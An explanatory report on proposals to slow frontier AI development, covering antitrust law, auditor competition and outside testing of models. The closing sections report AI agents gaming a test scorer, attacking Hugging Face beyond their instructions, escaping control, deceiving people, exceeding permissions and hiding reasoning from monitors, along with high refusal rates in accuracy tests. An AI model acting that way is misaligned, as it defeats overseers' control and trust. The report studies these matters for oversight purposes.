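In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei cited this incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

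Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought regulation of all American frontier developers would work best, because it would cover companies unwilling to take part voluntarily. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

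Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support that day. Altman agreed that the industry had to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk's support was much weaker, since he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A few days later, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

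President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord therefore covers five developers and the main chip supplier. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

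Each company promised four layers of control:

- systems to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team to check that those systems work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure that managers fix problems

The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so under Gan's model it would do little to slow the race.

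Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November with an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the general pace of progress. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say more clearly whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country joined it.

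Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a separate plan on 30 November. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Like the accord, it would deal mainly with how companies control their systems. But the G20 includes China, so the compact could reach developers that no American agreement can bind.

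### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without any weighing, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. These are called illegal per se. A court could well treat an agreement between developers to delay new models as a restriction of output.

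Developers who agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it improves safety. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because competing on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because an accident could kill people who never bought the product, but companies can't count on that.

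The legal risk depends on how developers arrange a slowdown. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme, which make up the last four rows here:

| Arrangement | Legal risk under the Sherman Act |
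|---|---|
| Rivals share reports of attacks and safety incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any model fails | Uncertain |
| Rivals sign an agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires every developer to pause | None for obeying it |

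A pause is more likely to last if the parties commit to it in writing, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Developers can already cooperate in many ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Many developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover weaknesses in AI models, incident reports and defensive methods. This approach fits agreements on release dates or training budgets much less well.

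Companies have little general guidance on which agreements antitrust law allows. The two agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, and they began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Under the old guidelines, the agencies would leave most collaborations alone if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market. A similar limit would not help developers slow the frontier. If market shares resemble shares of computing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each exceed 20% alone, so an agreement under the limit would exclude them and leave them free to race.

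### The dispute over an exemption

In his first essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

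Six days after the essay appeared, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies. They claim that the executives' statements of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the subscribers acknowledge AI's potential dangers. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. To win, they must prove that the executives reached an agreement, but Altman's and Musk's public replies set no speed or date.

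The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue over a particular kind of cooperation, and judges may find their reasoning persuasive, but the promise doesn't stop state governments or customers from suing. Only Congress can block those suits, by passing an antitrust exemption.

Felstead gives the best argument for more legal protection. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, and further lawsuits usually follow, so lawyers may advise companies against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed. With legal protection, rivals could make binding promises, inspect each other's compliance and penalise anyone who cheated. Felstead wants the protection to cover only a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

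The companies' own request seems to have become broader. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one. By 7 October, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would be a much larger concession than permission to talk.

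In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and instead propose rules for safety talks that would apply until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Officials from both parties are sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from new competitors. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, replied that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that genuine safety collaboration is already legal.

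Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many would welcome official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names or a count.

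These objections are convincing for conversations about safety, which seem to need clear guidance more than a new law, but they are less convincing for a slowdown. A developer can make its own product safer, as Kanter says, but it can't remove the pressure from rivals by itself, and the cybersecurity guidance wouldn't protect an agreement that tried to. Congress would have to act whether it let the leading developers agree on a limit or set one for every developer itself. A statutory limit would bind companies that refused to join an agreement and give the public some say. An exemption wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down, but it would let engineers adjust the details faster as the technology changed.

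If Congress chose an antitrust exemption, it could make the exemption temporary and require a public agency to approve each agreement. It could also require developers to send sensitive information to an outside evaluator instead of to each other. This would give rivals less opportunity to exchange product plans, which is one of the main antitrust concerns. The evaluator could report which developers were keeping to the agreed pace, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

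### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics quoted in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen them just as many others are trying to catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich, established ones could afford to comply. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

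The objection about cost is that fixed expenses burden small developers most. For example, if audits and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A law could avoid this by applying only to developers that use a great deal of computing for training. Small companies would then pay nothing until they approached the frontier, and a company that can spend $5 billion on developing a model can probably find another $50 million. Medium-sized developers just above the threshold would suffer most, so the costs should rise gradually with size.

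The effect of a speed limit depends more on its design. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a capability index, a follower scores 90, and each normally gains 5 points a month. If the rule limits every developer to a gain of 1 point a month, the follower stays 10 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. That would entrench the leader, as the critics fear. The rule could instead cap the score any developer may reach, with the cap starting at 100 and rising by 1 point a month. The follower could then keep gaining 5 points a month and would catch up in two and a half months.

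A cap like this would help smaller companies and preserve competition. But it would help foreign developers too, so Amodei combines his plan with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. It would also bring more companies to the frontier, each of which could have an accident. If the cap ended suddenly, the developers would resume the race from nearly equal positions, which could make it fiercer than before.

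Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities while research continues would probably entrench the leaders most, since only they could use the withheld models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition could produce the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, so it might gain from preserving the existing order. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied with a safety law, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Those positions would be odd for a company that wanted only protection from competitors, but they don't guarantee that a slowdown would be fair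 to Anthropic's rivals.

### Slowing down alone

OpenAI has the clearest record of delays. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model. On 26 September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training a second time. Two days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in safety tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. These delays set OpenAI back, but they were responses to failures in its own systems and lasted weeks or months.

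Anthropic's restraint is harder to measure. Amodei promised in September to slow the development of frontier models, and later wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because METR compared whole years, Anthropic might have slowed somewhat after September and still been much faster than in 2025.

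There is little sign that rivals slowed down when OpenAI did, as Gan's model would predict for a small slowdown. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the July incident had happened to it, but in the same essay he complained that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, when OpenAI paused. The comparison is rough, because progress might have been even faster without the pause. A better test would compare how much computing power each rival used to improve its models before and after the pause, but developers don't routinely publish those figures.

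## What happened when other industries had several auditors

Most plans for slowing AI development rely on outside auditors or evaluators to check that developers keep their promises. AI auditing is too new to show whether several auditors would do this better than one. But factories, borrowers and car owners have had competing auditors for decades, and economists have found that the results depend heavily on who chooses the auditor.

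### Shopping for a lenient verdict

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor (the auditee-pays model). Auditor shopping means using that choice to get a favourable verdict, and it can defeat an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous product by mistake, independently of the others. A company that can consult five auditors in private and publish only the best verdict has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting a dangerous product passed. If all five must publish and one failing verdict stops the product, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5).

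| Number of auditors | Chance of a pass if the company publishes only the best verdict | Chance of a pass if every verdict counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

In the earlier calculations, as in the right-hand column, every independent observer could publish its findings. When the company decides whose verdict the public sees, extra auditors make the public less safe. Shared blind spots would move the figures in both columns back towards 10%.

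Auditors also adapt to what their clients want. An auditor that fails too many clients loses them to rivals, so it has a reason to relax its standards before anyone asks. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have complained about this themselves. According to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise high-quality ratings. He complained that some issuers of debt hired whichever agency would give the top rating while requiring the least extra protection against losses.

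In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the dishonest act provokes an emotional reaction.

### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, licensed private businesses, mostly repair garages, test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They make far more from repairs than from tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs more than $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and about half the revenue from such work is typically gross profit. The paper also found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year.

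Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for differences in model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that should fail passes instead. Pass rates kept rising up to the sixth competitor, although each added less than the one before.

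Garage locations aren't random, so areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But police forces, universities and utilities also run test centres for their own vehicles. These centres have no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when they had more garages nearby.

Competition increased leniency more for cars from 2000 or earlier, which are easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes and test the car before its computer has finished checking for new faults, and the rules allow two unfinished checks on these older cars but only one on newer ones. Competition had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency.

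This is good evidence that competition encourages cheating, but one more competitor explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older test, which measured exhaust directly, estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. New York did try to stop the fraud. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

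### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, began to grow quickly in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

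Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave companies higher credit ratings where Fitch, their competitor, had a larger market share. In an industry where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better than it would otherwise have had. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the figure was about one in nine. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, which suggests that the ratings contained less information about risk.

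The most direct test of ratings is whether they predict default. Agencies divide borrowers into investment grade, which they consider fairly safe, and speculative grade. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch had 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%. When Becker and Milbourn compared just the most common rating in each grade, the ratio fell less, from 2.4 to 1.5. Fewer than 200 companies in the data defaulted, so these ratios are imprecise.

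Companies' accounts predicted defaults about as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so harder-to-predict defaults there probably don't explain the decline.

Auditor shopping doesn't explain it either. Moody's and S&P rated virtually every public corporate bond, whether or not the issuer paid them, so an issuer gained nothing by turning one away. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for many years has a strong reason to protect its name, even if this annoys a client today, but that reason weakens if it expects a rival to take some of those profits. Mistakes also take years to come to light, because a company may default long after an agency first rates its bonds.

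Competition has improved information in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and soon find out whether it was right.

Rating agencies used to charge investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it hard to stop investors from sharing reports. Who pays still seems to affect ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency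 probably had more business at stake.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their auditors, but the state had tried to keep the auditors honest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report.

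These safeguards didn't work. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the existing system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

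- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

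Near the end of the experiment the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The table shows how the two systems compared:

| Result | Factory chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central pool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particles in smoke that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
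| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors still cheated, judging by the 39% in the first row. The improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory it was assigned to than at one that had hired it.

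About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

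The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most reason to fear accurate audits, because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations but threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each depends on the others. If auditors are assigned but nobody checks their work, a factory can bribe them. If somebody checks their work but factories still choose their auditors, those known for leniency still get more work. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors have a reason to make up numbers.

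Some separate evidence supports two parts of the reform. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a college rechecked one of their factories. The researchers estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

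### Arthur Andersen and the remaining four

Auditors can be lenient even when only a few firms compete for clients, although a firm with few rivals can more easily withstand losing a client and has a valuable reputation to protect. Five firms audited most large American companies in 2001. One of them, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had greatly overstated its profits. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other work.

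Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer, and tens of thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm's business was already gone.

That left Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. Large companies often have fewer than four to choose from, because an auditor can't independently examine a company it also advises on important matters. Having so few firms also makes each one hard to punish, because regulators can't easily do without it. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers thought the government was afraid of reducing the four firms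 to three.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit inspects the firms that audit public companies. As Duflo and colleagues explain, it also decides who may carry out such audits, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains.

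Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may have better incentives in a concentrated market, but conclude from recent American history that concentration doesn't keep audits reliable without a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

### Where governments do the auditing

A government can avoid auditor shopping by doing the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or poorly understood, the checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They also tended to be more involved in industries with few companies.

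In nuclear cybersecurity, public officials and the plants' own staff collect the evidence together, and the officials judge it. The Federal Communications Commission leaves most testing of radio devices to private organisations, because there are too many devices for it to examine and a faulty one does relatively little harm. Private firms audit company accounts for similar reasons.

Direct auditing takes a large and specialised staff. More than 70% of people on the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a market as large as the United States would need hundreds of employees. They expect that a single threat, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, might require up to a dozen people. These estimates are rough, and they are based on an American industry that was worth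 $25 billion in 2024 and is far larger now.

The comparison describes how governments divide auditing work but doesn't measure how good the audits are. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit its industry's risks, and nine cases are too few to test this. A public auditor also has weaknesses, since politicians can cut its budget and, if it is the only auditor, nobody else is checking for its mistakes.

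The division of auditing work between public bodies and private auditors can change as an industry matures. In fields such as aviation and medical products, public bodies used what they learned from their access to companies to write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. Starting frontier AI auditing with private auditors and no agreed standards would reverse that order.

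### The condition, and its limits for AI

These studies suggest that several auditors help when the audited company does not choose among them. Dozens of audit firms competed for work in Gujarat both before and during the experiment. They reported far more honestly when factories could no longer pick them, and a second organisation could then expose their errors without fear of losing a client. Taking away the choice may not be enough by itself, since credit rating standards at Moody's and S&P slipped even though issuers couldn't avoid the two agencies. Issuers still provided most of the agencies' income.

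The Gujarat reform depended on a settled way to measure pollution. An auditor and an engineering college could use the same instruments at the same chimney and expect similar results, so a large gap between their readings was a sign of cheating or carelessness. But two competent AI evaluators can reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous because they gave it different tools, asked different questions or set different thresholds for danger. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, they might copy the usual methods, which would strengthen the blind spots they already share.

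AI systems also change quickly. The typical repeat visit in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, when the factory was still much the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. A second evaluator ten days later might be testing a different system, unless the developer had preserved the audited version.

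Deception is also harder to rule out in AI audits. Factory managers who know when the auditor is coming can switch on their filters for the day, so the colleges arrived unannounced. An evaluator can't easily do the same with a model that has learned to recognise tests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and at the highest level an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the developer. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

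Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories than with a handful of developers. An expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on cyberattacks, and auditors need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where they first have to learn a client's business. With five developers, rechecking 20% of audits would mean rechecking only one, so a regulator would probably have to recheck them all.

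Gujarat also had a law that required audits and a regulator willing to shut down the worst offenders. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others took the risk. An AI developer that audits itself voluntarily can also skip an audit, with much less risk of punishment.

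## What outside testers of frontier models have done, and with what resources

No law requires outside tests of unreleased frontier models, so outsiders have tested them only when developers agreed. Developers have let government institutes and nonprofits test these models, and two developers have tested each other's public models. The testers have corrected some of the companies' mistakes and found some alarming behaviour. They have mostly agreed with developers that a catastrophe was unlikely in the near term, but they have had far less time, money and computing power than the developers to check this.

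### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude model played the user in long simulated conversations, and another graded the results. None of the models was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted things like bomb recipes, usually after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear.

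OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a company's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their safety rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

Both companies' tests put o3 among the best models, but their results differed on o4-mini. OpenAI found it harder to trick than the Claude models, while Anthropic found it too willing to cooperate with misuse. Both findings can be true, because a model may resist an elaborate trick and still grant a plain request when its instructions encourage it to. Either company's results alone would have given a misleading picture of how safe o4-mini was.

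Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out the tests that depend on that reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, since each knew its own models much better. By the time they published in late August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither set of results covered.

### Checking a developer's own argument

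When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it examines the company's argument instead of building its own. The first report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that led to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review took ten weeks. METR read an unredacted draft, a critique by one of Anthropic's safety teams and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on.

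On one of these assumptions, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's significant objections fell from six to three during the review, and METR agreed in the end that the risk was low.

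METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more compute, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

In March 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but it considered several steps in Anthropic's argument weak. METR based some of its confidence on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that did not exist before the release.

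Two months later METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the claim, but it accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

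METR's reviews can catch mistakes only in the parts of a report they cover. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The discovery led the company to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR's earlier reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so they could not catch this mistake.

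### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them.

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 agents, which fits that expectation.

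For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what the agents could do. When success was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

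Much of the evidence about monitoring and training came from the four companies themselves. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between them, so the public can't tell which was most exposed. According to METR, outside testers found new weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems in separate three-week exercises.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

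OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, and they began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. They later returned twice, for a total of six days on site. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' unauthorised message board, and they had questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They expanded and revised their account significantly after each return, so it would have been much poorer if they had stopped after two days.

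According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their hacking test so that they could cheat. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but joined because it might help the other agents.

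The three investigators could not read this much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

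They could not question the internal prototype model behind the other 95%. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigation therefore provides much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether they would do it again.

### Government institutes

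In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The UK AI Safety Institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

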